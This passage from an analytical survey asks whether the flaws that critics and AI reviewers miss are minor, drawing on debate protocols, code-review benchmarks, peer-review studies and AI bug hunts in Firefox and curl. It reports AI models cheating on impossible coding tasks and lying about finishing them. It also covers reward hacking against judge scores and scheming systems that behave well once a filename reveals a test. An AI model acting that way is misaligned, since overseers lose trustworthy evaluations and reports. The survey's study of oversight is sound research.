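His example of leaded gasoline gives a better reason to expect missed flaws to be severe. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would not have revealed the damage, which appeared only after decades of large-scale use. Such a delay makes a flaw harder to notice and also increases the harm it does. If a flaw does the same amount of harm each year until somebody fixes it, finding it after thirty years rather than one week makes the total about 1,560 times as large. Whatever hides the flaw from users may also hide it from a critic.

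This link depends on the critic using the same evidence as everyone else. Critics can also reason from what people already know about the materials, as some did with lead. In 1925, Alice Hamilton and other public health experts warned that leaded gasoline would poison people, and the industry sold it anyway. Leaded gasoline is therefore partly an example of a flaw that critics caught and nobody fixed.

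Under the heading "Does This Prove Too Much?", Wentworth raises the objection that organizations have always given people reasons to hide problems, yet humanity has survived. He answers that wiping out the human species was hard with twentieth-century capabilities. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that hidden problems, which have mostly been survivable so far, become catastrophic only when the technology is powerful enough.

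Much of what people know about preventing accidents came from earlier accidents, so that knowledge helps least with a danger that allows only one. This weakens the optimistic argument of a commenter on the fusion scenario, who suspects that accident rates have been falling for centuries, as people learned how accidents happen and took more care, and sees no reason why they couldn't approach zero.

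Training on approval also doesn't have to hide problems in the way Wentworth describes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. When a model trained directly on a judge's scores, the scores kept rising while its true accuracy peaked and then fell, but scores and accuracy rose together when two models trained by debating in front of the judge. Wentworth's story had no opponent with a reason to point out the errors missing from the dashboard. However, the team counted wrong answers and didn't measure how harmful they were.

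### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even with an opponent, debate can fail when both sides know an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. Barnes and Christiano improved the rules several times to stop various kinds of cheating, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

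Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest debater could deny that it has any factors in the following way.

1. The debater claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it, and picks X so that both halves of the claim look about equally likely.
2. The honest opponent knows that at least one half is false but not which. An opponent who could always tell would be able to factor the number.
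3. The opponent has to guess, and the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two again.
4. After many rounds, the range is small enough for the judge to check. It almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater wins.

In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always name a half where Alice's count was wrong. Here he can't, although he is just as sure that she is wrong.

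Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in practice, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. They worry more about ordinary arguments with the same structure, and give a general recipe for making them. A debater defending a false answer picks a related claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both A and that if A is true, the answer is right. Exactly one of these two statements is false, and an opponent who is unsure about A can't tell which. Splitting each statement the same way gives four statements, one of them false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024, still with only one false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

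The honest debater can still object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. A judge who accepts the objection will reject many true conclusions, and one who ignores it will accept false ones. Checking every step would solve the problem for short arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this often won't be possible, because an AI system's own computation may be short while a version that a person could follow has far too many steps for the system to write out.

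The recipe for obfuscated arguments works just as well for a trivial falsehood as for a disastrous one, so the detection rate among these arguments would not rise with severity. The optimistic view depends on a rate that rises steeply. But a flat rate is no reason to think hidden flaws are worse than others. The evidence is also limited, because Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

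*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed reply. In its version of debate, the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, breaks an answer into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debaters break that subclaim down in the same way, and repeat the process until a person can judge what is left. The prover is rewarded only if it gets the direction right, and the reward grows with the size of the estimator's error.

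Suppose the prover presents ten subclaims and knows that one is false, but not which one. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still reject the overall answer, because those estimates imply that one of the ten is false. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so a prover that can't find its own mistake can't profit from hiding it.

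Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do about this well against any dishonest prover, using computation they describe as comparable to the prover's. The proof builds the estimator from repeated calls to the prover's own abilities, so it assumes that neither side knows much that the other can't access. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows by a factor of about eight for every subclaim added to a step, so they keep the number of subclaims small.

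Honest provers face a further condition called stability, because an estimator could otherwise defeat a sound argument by doubting every part of it a little. Write e for the largest chance that the answer to any one subclaim is wrong, and σ for how sensitive the argument is to such errors. An argument is stable to degree σ if

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}] \le \sigma e$$

Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so σ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing, however the errors are related. By contrast, an argument with ten steps that must all hold has a σ of 10, because an error in any step invalidates it.

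The difference matters more as the debate gets deeper. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^{d+1}}$$

where d is the depth of the breakdown. At a depth of 5, this is about 1 in 4,000 when σ is 4 and one in a million when σ is 10. Training would have to pick up that signal among much larger random gains and losses.

The protocol rejects a true answer if it has no stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety, which is accurate if people can do without the answer. Rejection is less safe if the answer was a warning, or if a company under pressure uses the rejected work anyway. They also require that an honest prover be able to answer every subclaim correctly, which rules out cases where a model gets the right answer without being able to justify the steps. Three researchers found an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version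 and repaired it by changing the definition of stability.

Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees correct answers on all but a small share of questions, and it counts every question equally. If 0.5% of answers are still wrong, they could be the most harmful 0.5%. Prover-estimator debate is a promising reply to the claim that obfuscated flaws are bound to get through, but it doesn't address whether the ones that do are minor.

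Nor has anyone shown that models can learn to play the game well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play it on questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement, and the prover's behavior barely changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. Their largest model had eight billion parameters, their debates were shallow, and they did not test hidden flaws. At most, the result suggests that incentives that work in theory may be too weak to train models with.

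### Sound parts that add up to a false whole

Every flaw discussed so far is in some part of the work, even if nobody can find it, but Bowkis and colleagues describe a failure in which every part can be correct. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They assume that the research agents aren't scheming, so the danger comes entirely from honest mistakes.

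Producing the assessment involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious damage and see what happens, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can learn about the real system from the results, with no known right answer to check their judgment against.

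Combining the results is another such task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may rest on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and if that assumption is false, the evidence from all ten is unreliable.

The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers bring the chance down to about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 10% chance, even after reading all ten, that their shared assumption is false, which would make the papers worthless and leave the chance of scheming at 50%. The overall chance is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. A critic who checked the papers one by one might find nothing wrong,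 because each paper's results and stated uncertainty could be correct.

Agents that share training data and weights tend to share mistakes, and so do human reviewers with the same background. The links between papers can also change without warning. For example, if a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that ruled this out fails at the same time. Reading only the most important papers would simplify the calculation, but the result would then depend on who chose them.

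Bowkis and colleagues also expect some errors to be hard to catch because no person would make them. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the system taking it. The system could then behave well only because it knew what the test was for. The filename could invalidate the experiment, and a reviewer might never think to look at it. A severe flaw that leaves a single trace, as this one does, defeats the optimist's argument about large consequences. The optimist can reply that once somebody has thought of the problem, a critic can check every filename.

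Their evidence from current models is weaker because it comes from behavior that testers caught. They cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which lied about finishing such tasks 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are easy to catch now but argue that this could change as the tasks get harder to check.

The best reply to the argument about combining evidence is that a critic can examine the combination too. Barnes and Christiano met a small version of the problem when dishonest debaters made claims that were each correct but together misleading. They added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest side could attack the inference instead of the claims. When answers depended on each other, they had debaters give the probability of one claim assuming another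 was true. Someone reviewing the ten papers could do the same, and ask how much the tenth adds if the assumption behind the other nine is wrong.

A critic also has ten chances to notice an assumption that ten papers rely on, unless the critic shares it. The rule about dependent answers has a similar limit, because a debater has to suspect a link before asking about it. Bowkis and colleagues consider existing oversight methods inadequate for this reason, but they suggest borrowing tools from forecasting and safety engineering, where people explicitly map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

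A false assessment also does its worst damage only if the system is dangerous. In the example with a 5% chance of scheming, a company that believed the figure of 0.1% and released the system would have a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The error is still severe, because a 5% risk of catastrophe is far too high and nobody could safely test the assessment before release.

Bowkis and colleagues argue from reasoning and examples, and they don't measure how severe undetected errors are. They propose an experiment that would. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, another team would look for them with AI assistance, and the researchers would record the type and severity of the errors the second team missed.

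## Whether critics catch severe flaws more often than minor ones

In most studies that sort flaws by severity, critics catch a larger share of the severe flaws than of the minor ones. The gap is usually 5 to 20 percentage points. When severity is defined by harm, even the best critics miss about a third of the worst flaws. The evidence comes from computer programs and scientific papers, and most of it concerns flaws that somebody had already found.

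### Defects in code

*From Static to Dynamic* has the largest set of measurements. Its benchmark, MCR-Bench, contains 2,269 code review tasks, each of which follows a real pull request through at least two rounds of comments and revisions. Each of seven AI models reads the code change and the discussion so far and lists the defects, and another model checks whether its comments match the known ones.

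| Severity | Share of defects | Average detection rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 22.3% | 40.5% | 21.5% | 58.1% |
| Minor | 24.5% | 40.4% | 24.6% | 56.1% |
| Normal | 29.7% | 45.1% | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| Major | 20.2% | 51.6% | 42.3% | 67.1% |
| Blocker | 2.3% | 42.2% | 27.3% | 60.7% |
| Critical | 0.9% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 66.7% |

All seven models caught a larger share of critical defects than of trivial ones. After inspecting a sample of cases by hand, the researchers concluded that severe defects change the program's behavior more and leave clearer signals in the code, the reviewers' discussion and later revisions. Minor defects more often depend on fine points of meaning or a project's own conventions. These results give some support to the optimist's argument that large consequences leave more traces.

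But some of those traces came from other reviewers. If a reviewer noticed a crash in the first round and argued about it with the author, a model working on the second round could read the argument. Part of the gap may therefore exist because people discuss severe defects more, and a critic reading new work would have no such discussion to draw on.

Blockers don't fit the pattern. Every model did worse on them than on major defects, and GPT-5.2 did worse on them than on trivial ones. This is probably because a blocker is defined as a defect that stops development or testing, so the team can't merge the change until someone fixes it. Such a defect delays the project, but it could be something like a broken build script that never harms a user. Blockers may therefore not belong between major and critical on a scale of harm.

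The benchmark also has few defects at the two highest severity levels, roughly 125 blockers and 50 critical defects, based on an average of 2.37 defects per task. A detection rate near 50% measured on 50 defects has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the data can't show whether critical defects are easier to find than major ones. The 11-point gap in detection between major and minor defects is much more reliable, because there are more than a thousand of each.

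The results by defect type are less encouraging. The models caught 42% of security and privacy defects, compared with 41% of layout and style defects and 56% of missing checks for errors and unexpected states. This is weak evidence because only about 34 defects concerned security, but that is the category where a high rate would matter most.

Four programmers also worked out why the models missed defects. In 25.1% of cases, the model lost track of an unresolved defect from an earlier round, and in 15.2% it treated a partial fix as complete. A running list of open defects might prevent many of these misses. Another 23.4% involved long-range dependencies, where a change in one file causes a problem in another. In 22.3%, catching the defect required understanding what the code was supposed to do. In 6.5%, the model accepted a claim from the developer that it should have checked.

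Long-range dependencies give a reason to doubt that critics miss mostly minor flaws. A change can be severe because it breaks code in many distant files, yet most of the signs of that damage lie outside the lines under review. The programmers did not sort the causes by severity, so their count doesn't show whether severe defects were more likely to be missed for this reason.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests AI critics on bugs that human reviewers had missed. The researchers took bug reports from open-source Python projects, traced the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them, and asked the critics to review that pull request. The main test uses 174 bugs. When prompted to look again for anything it had missed, GPT-5.2 caught 45.8% of high-severity bugs and 27.0% of medium-severity ones, and GPT-5-mini caught 48.8% and 26.0%. Two smaller open-weight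 models showed no clear difference between the two severity levels.

The gap of about 20 points is larger than the average gap in MCR-Bench, and it appeared on flaws that people had let through. None of these critics could run the code, so a reviewer that could would probably catch more flaws.

Results are mixed on whether more capable critics are more sensitive to severity. Only the two strongest models showed the gap here. On MCR-Bench, however, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max had the lowest overall detection rates, yet they detected critical defects at rates 17 and 18 points higher than trivial ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall rate, and its difference was only 8 points.

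### Flaws in scientific papers

In *PRISM* (2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues compared human reviewers with five AI reviewing systems on 600 papers from three machine-learning conferences. An AI judge extracted the criticisms from all the reviews of each paper, discarded those it considered invalid and pooled the rest. It then labeled each flaw as critical (such as a flawed proof or methodological error) or minor (such as a typo or formatting problem). A reviewer's detection rate is the share of the pooled flaws that that reviewer reported.

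| Reviewer | Critical flaws | Minor flaws | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.1% | 25.3% | +5.8 |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% | +4.4 |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% | +11.8 |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% | +17.4 |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% | −1.1 |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% | −7.1 |

SEA's gap is too small to mean much, but TreeReview's isn't. TreeReview spent about 26% of its effort on presentation, while the other AI systems spent roughly 7–14%. A critic that looks for formatting problems will find them, so the direction of the gap depends partly on what designers tell the critic to do.

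Detection rates also depend on what reviewers choose to write down. Human reviewers reported only a quarter of the minor flaws, such as typos, but as experienced researchers they probably noticed many of the others and left them out. A low detection rate for minor flaws can therefore reflect good priorities, while a low rate for critical flaws more likely means that reviewers didn't notice them.

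Phan and colleagues find further evidence that human reviewers are sensitive to severity by comparing rejected papers with accepted ones. Human reviewers detected critical flaws at a rate about 5 points higher on rejected papers, against about 2 points higher for minor flaws. The AI systems' detection rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. But conferences reject papers partly because reviewers find critical flaws in them, so some of the human pattern would appear even if reviewers found those flaws by luck.

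The severity labels are not very reliable. Fifteen senior researchers re-scored flaws from 25 papers, and their agreement with the AI judge on severity had a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Phan and colleagues also report that the labels were always within one step of each other, but the scale has only two labels, so this would be true even if the researchers and the judge disagreed on every flaw.

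Random labeling errors would hide part of the real gap, because they mix critical and minor flaws. Suppose the experts are right, half the flaws are critical, and the judge errs equally in both directions. A kappa of 0.33 then means the judge mislabels about a third of the flaws, and the true gap is three times the measured one. Human reviewers would be about 18 points better at catching critical flaws than minor ones, and Reviewer2 would catch roughly 82% of critical flaws and 29% of minor ones.

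That reading is the most favorable to the view that the flaws critics miss matter least, but it assumes the judge's errors are random, and they may not be. If the judge tends to call a flaw critical when a reviewer describes it forcefully, the label partly reflects how noticeable the flaw was, and the measured gap in catch rates between severe and minor flaws is too large.

### Errors planted on purpose

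When researchers plant errors in a paper, they can count the ones reviewers miss. In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a fictitious paper with ten major and thirteen minor errors. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors and 25% of the minor ones, while those who recommended acceptance found 17% of the major errors and 12% of the minor ones.

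A larger experiment at the medical journal *BMJ* had similar rates for major errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On average, the reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%, and training hardly helped. If an editor used three such reviewers and their misses were independent, all three would still miss a typical major error about a third of the time.

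Individual results varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58. Detection also varied greatly by type of error. Of the major errors, reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, which undermines the comparison between treatment groups. Over 60% of those who rejected the papers reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Since the average for major errors was only about 30%, reviewers must have found some of the others much less often. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about the study's context as ones that editors shouldn't expect reviewers to catch.

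Some of those reviewers may have noticed more than they reported. In an earlier test, the *BMJ* sent about 300 reviewers a paper with eight planted errors, and none reported more than five. One of them later wrote to Times Higher Education that she had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted. Richard Smith, the editor who ran the test, replied there that she had no evidence that other reviewers had done the same. He maintained that most reviewers fail to spot most errors, including some egregious ones.

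If a reviewer stops before listing every flaw, the unlisted ones do no harm when the editor rejects the paper. But if the author fixes only the listed flaws and then uses the work, the others remain in it. People often use AI critics' comments this way, to repair a program or a report.

Studies of AI reviewers have also planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning, and graded their severity as subtle, clear or blatant. In effect, this scale measures how visible an error is. A subtle numerical error is a small mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one is a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. For nearly every system, the average detection rate rose from subtle to blatant errors.

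We'd expect a critic to catch blatant errors more often than subtle ones, because "blatant" means easy to see. Percentages that add up to 110 might be a harmless slip in a table, while a wrong sign in a small term of an equation, which counts as subtle, could change a result that other people rely on. The study therefore can't show whether critics are better at finding harmful errors, even though its labels resemble those in the other studies.

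The choice of critic affected the share of errors caught more than severity does in the code benchmarks. Given the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of all errors they caught. The best system in each field caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

The experimenter's skill at planting errors also affects these rates. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test made of 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first version was useless because the models caught the errors too easily. The experimenters had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make the errors harder to catch. The same critic could thus seem nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on how subtle the planted errors are.

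### Flaws that nobody found

The most serious objection to these results is that somebody was able to find nearly all the flaws in them. MCR-Bench includes only defects that human reviewers raised, and it excludes changes that later turned out to have introduced bugs. This removes the cases in which human reviewers are known to have missed a flaw, though the exclusion makes sense for a benchmark because an incomplete answer key would penalize a model for reporting a real bug. The researchers also discarded tasks on which three runs of their labeling process disagreed, and they accept that this may have removed some especially difficult cases.

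PRISM has a similar problem, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of flaws in a paper is unobservable. Its effect can be worked out exactly. Every valid flaw that a reviewer reports goes into the pool, so the true detection rate d for flaws of a given severity is

$$d = r \times c$$

where r is the rate measured against the pool and c is the share of all real flaws of that severity that the pool contains. If the pool contains 60% of a paper's critical flaws, a reviewer with a measured rate of 31.1% has really caught about 19% of them.

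The result can reverse if the pool's coverage, c, differs between the two severities. Human reviewers caught 31.1% of pooled critical flaws and 25.3% of pooled minor ones. If the pool's coverage of critical flaws is less than 81% of its coverage of minor ones, human reviewers catch a smaller share of all critical flaws than of all minor ones. For Reviewer2, the threshold is 73%.

Coverage could be lower for either group. Subtle mistakes in proofs might escape every reviewer, human and AI, which would make the true gap smaller than it looks or even reverse it. Reviewers also leave out many typos, which would lower coverage of minor flaws and make the true gap larger than it looks. PRISM has no data that could distinguish these cases.

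CR-Bench-v2 partly answers the objection, because its bugs had escaped the original human reviewers. But it includes only bugs that someone later ran into, reported and fixed. An AI model also screened the bugs and kept only those that more careful review might have prevented. Pereira and colleagues then removed every bug that they couldn't trace to a single pull request. They explain in the first version of *CR-Bench* (2026) that no reviewer of one pull request could have identified such a bug. These steps reduced 500 bugs to 174, and they exclude flaws that arise when several changes, each sound on its own, combine badly.

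Studies that plant errors don't depend on flaws being discovered later, but someone has to think of the errors to plant. None of the four methods can include a flaw that no one has noticed or imagined, and the pessimist's argument is largely about such flaws.

### What the gap means for the remaining harm

The evidence suggests that, among known flaws, the ones critics miss are milder on average than the ones they catch, which is the first sense of "matters least". This pattern holds for all seven models in MCR-Bench, the two strongest in CR-Bench-v2, the human reviewers and three of the five AI systems in PRISM, and the reviewers in Baxt's experiment, but TreeReview is the clear exception.

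The second sense, that the harm left over is a small share of the total, doesn't hold for any of these critics at the measured rates. This is true however much worse a critical flaw is than a minor one, because the share of harm a critic prevents is its severity-weighted detection rate, which can't be higher than its best rate at any one level of severity. The average model in MCR-Bench therefore leaves at least 48% of the harm, even if critical defects cause nearly all of it. The minimum is about 33% for the best model in MCR-Bench, 36% for Reviewer2 and 51% for GPT-5-mini in CR-Bench-v2.

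In PRISM, unknown flaws can only lower the true detection rates, since c can't be more than 1. The objection that benchmarks contain only known flaws therefore casts doubt on the optimist's evidence for the first sense and strengthens the evidence against the second.

Critics might still catch the worst critical flaws almost every time and miss only the milder ones, since the severity labels are too coarse to distinguish the two. MCR-Bench has only about 50 critical defects, too few to show whether this happens. The critics were also far from the best possible setup, since most worked alone and those in CR-Bench-v2 had no tools. A team of several different critics that could run the code would probably catch more.

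The third sense, that the worst missed flaw is tolerable, requires a much higher detection rate than critics achieved in any of these studies. If a program contains three high-severity bugs and GPT-5-mini has an independent 48.8% chance of catching each one, it will miss at least one about 88% of the time.

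## What stronger critics find in work that had already passed review

Somebody had already noticed nearly all the flaws in those studies. To find flaws that reviewers missed, a stronger critic can re-examine work that has already passed review. If reviewers miss only trivial flaws, the stronger critic should find only trivial ones. Results differ widely among the re-examinations that counted flaws by severity. About two-thirds of the security flaws that AI models found in the Firefox browser were serious, but all the ones they found in two scans of the program curl were minor.

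### Summaries and chatbot answers

Saunders and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment. They asked paid labelers to list every flaw in a summary, and gave some of them eight suggestions from a model. The labelers with suggestions found about 50% more flaws. They found something wrong in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone.

Most of the extra flaws were minor, though the number of major and critical ones also rose. The average quality rating fell only from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra criticisms were unimportant. The deliberately misleading summaries are less reassuring. Their writers had instructions to make the hidden flaw severe, and labelers with suggestions still missed it more than half the time.

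The model may also have detected flaws that it didn't mention. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between a pair of the model's answers. In one, the model scored how likely each answer was to be flawed. In the other, the model criticized each answer and a person judged how severe the criticism was. For summaries, choosing by the model's scores gave better answers, and larger models did not close the gap. This could mean that the model detected problems it couldn't describe, or that its scores relied on clues such as writing style. The experiment does not show how severe the unmentioned flaws were.

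McAleese and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. They trained a separate model to judge whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where this model was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. Writing a criticism can evidently turn up flaws that a yes-or-no judgment misses.

In their best-known re-examination, the researchers ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that a human reviewer had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

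These figures suggest that a critic can direct people to answers worth rereading, but they don't show that CriticGPT found four times as many serious flaws. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from a separate exercise without that selection. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the "flawless" answers, 24% of that quarter is 6% of the total, the same yield as a second human reviewer. If it flagged half, the yield would be 12%. The reviewers also saw the criticism, which could have helped them notice a real flaw or persuaded them of an invented one.

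Even without a critic, a second person found a serious problem in about 6% of the answers that the first had found nothing wrong with. So some serious flaws get through because the first reviewer was careless or unlucky, and another reviewer of the same ability can catch them.

The bugs that contractors inserted for McAleese and colleagues were more severe and harder to catch than the ones a person had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. That doesn't show that hard-to-find bugs are usually more severe, because the contractors were trying to be subtle. They had access to a critic and were told to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The comparison also left out any ChatGPT bugs that nobody had noticed.

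### Software that experts had studied for years

Firefox is a much harder test because security researchers have examined its code for decades and its developers continuously run fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search by Anthropic employees using the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. They scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The reports led to 22 confirmed vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might be able to use. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many as it fixed at that severity in all of 2025.

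The search also found dozens of bugs with no direct security risk, some of which made the browser worse to use, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

Mozilla then built its own system for finding bugs and ran it with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The system could write and run test cases, which let it discard suspected bugs that it couldn't reproduce. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives the severity of the 271 security bugs the model found for one release: 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. One of the published examples had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20. A very small test page was enough to trigger a third, yet fuzzing had missed it for years.

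Few of the 271 Firefox bugs appeared individually in Mozilla's official advisory because Mozilla routinely groups bugs that it finds internally under a few shared entries. Mozilla rated two-thirds of the 271 as high severity. Before it published these ratings, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* offered low severity as one likely explanation for the small number of individual entries.

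Mozilla rates a vulnerability "high" if normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A moderate one would be just as serious if it didn't require unusual and complex steps from the victim, and a low one is an annoyance such as a safe crash. Mozilla usually bases the high rating on the type of memory error, without testing whether an attacker could exploit it. Most high-severity bugs can't compromise Firefox by themselves, because the browser runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to escape it.

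To test how hard exploitation was, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had found and had it try several hundred times to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded with two of them, in a test environment without the sandbox and some other protections.

None of the 271 bugs had Mozilla's top rating, "critical", which it reserves for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to have used. A bug that sat in the code for 20 years without any known attack arguably did little harm, but that may be partly because attackers hadn't found it either. The same bug becomes more dangerous once attackers have equally strong models.

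The results for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, were much milder. In May 2026, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report on a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, at low severity. It classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false alarms, because curl's documentation already described the behavior. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities.

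A larger scan in November had a similar outcome. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an Anthropic service reported 45 vulnerabilities and rated one medium and 44 low. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all at low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg observes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into.

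| Re-examination | High severity | Moderate or low severity | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Opus 4.6 | 14 | 8 | dozens |
| Firefox, Mythos Preview | 180 | 91 | not reported |
| curl, Mythos Preview (May) | 0 | 1 | about 21 |
| curl, OSS-Scanner (November) | 0 | 5 | 36, plus 23 not yet assessed |

Differences between the projects could explain the contrast. Other AI tools had led to 200–300 fixes in curl during the 8–10 months before the May scan, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, so the later scans could find only what those tools had left. The two projects also rate bugs differently. Mozilla assumes that certain memory errors are exploitable, while curl's maintainers have become stricter about what they call a vulnerability and now dismiss more reports of problems that are very unlikely to occur in real use.

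The six accepted flaws are also too few to show that curl had no serious ones left. Stenberg says that over 90% of the reports curl received in recent years were clearly below high severity. If 10% of real vulnerabilities were high severity, a random six would all fall below that level about 53% of the time.

In October, between the two scans, Stenberg brought forward a curl release to fix a high-severity vulnerability that someone had reported, along with 21 less serious ones. If that flaw was already in the code in May, the Mythos scan missed the worst problem there while reporting some twenty ordinary bugs.

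### Published research papers

The software audits concentrated on security, but Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for many kinds of mistakes in 2,500 peer-reviewed papers chosen at random from three leading AI conferences and journals. One copy of GPT-5 looked for errors with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs and inconsistent numbers. Another checked the list and marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader.

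The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. It flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where the papers had appeared. Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand. They confirmed 263 and judged 86 of those, about a third, substantive.

Some of the confirmed mistakes were very serious. In a paper on optimal control, one invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results. In a paper on neural networks for graphs, the reviewers constructed a counterexample which showed that a theorem was false as well as badly argued. At the other extreme, a robotics paper gave the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

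A third is too high an estimate for published papers in general, because Bianchi and colleagues chose the papers for this check from those in which the checker had flagged a substantive mistake. Only about 27% of all the papers meet that condition. If the 60 papers in the sample are typical of that group, the checker labeled about 860 (9%) of the roughly 9,700 real mistakes it found as substantive. The human reviewers also considered some mistakes that the checker had labeled minor to be substantive, and applying their judgments to all the papers raises the estimate to about 19%. Both figures are rough, since the reviewers sometimes disagreed with one another about severity.

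Even at these lower rates, the substantive mistakes could account for much of the harm. Suppose each does eight times as much harm as a minor one, which is the ratio between critical and minor flaws on the scale that Saunders and colleagues used. Substantive mistakes would then cause about 44% of the total harm if they make up 9% of the mistakes, and about 65% if they make up 19%.

The checker also had instructions to ignore questions of judgment, including experimental design. A paper with correct arithmetic and a badly designed experiment would therefore have passed, even if the design made its conclusion worthless.

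### Code that had passed its tests

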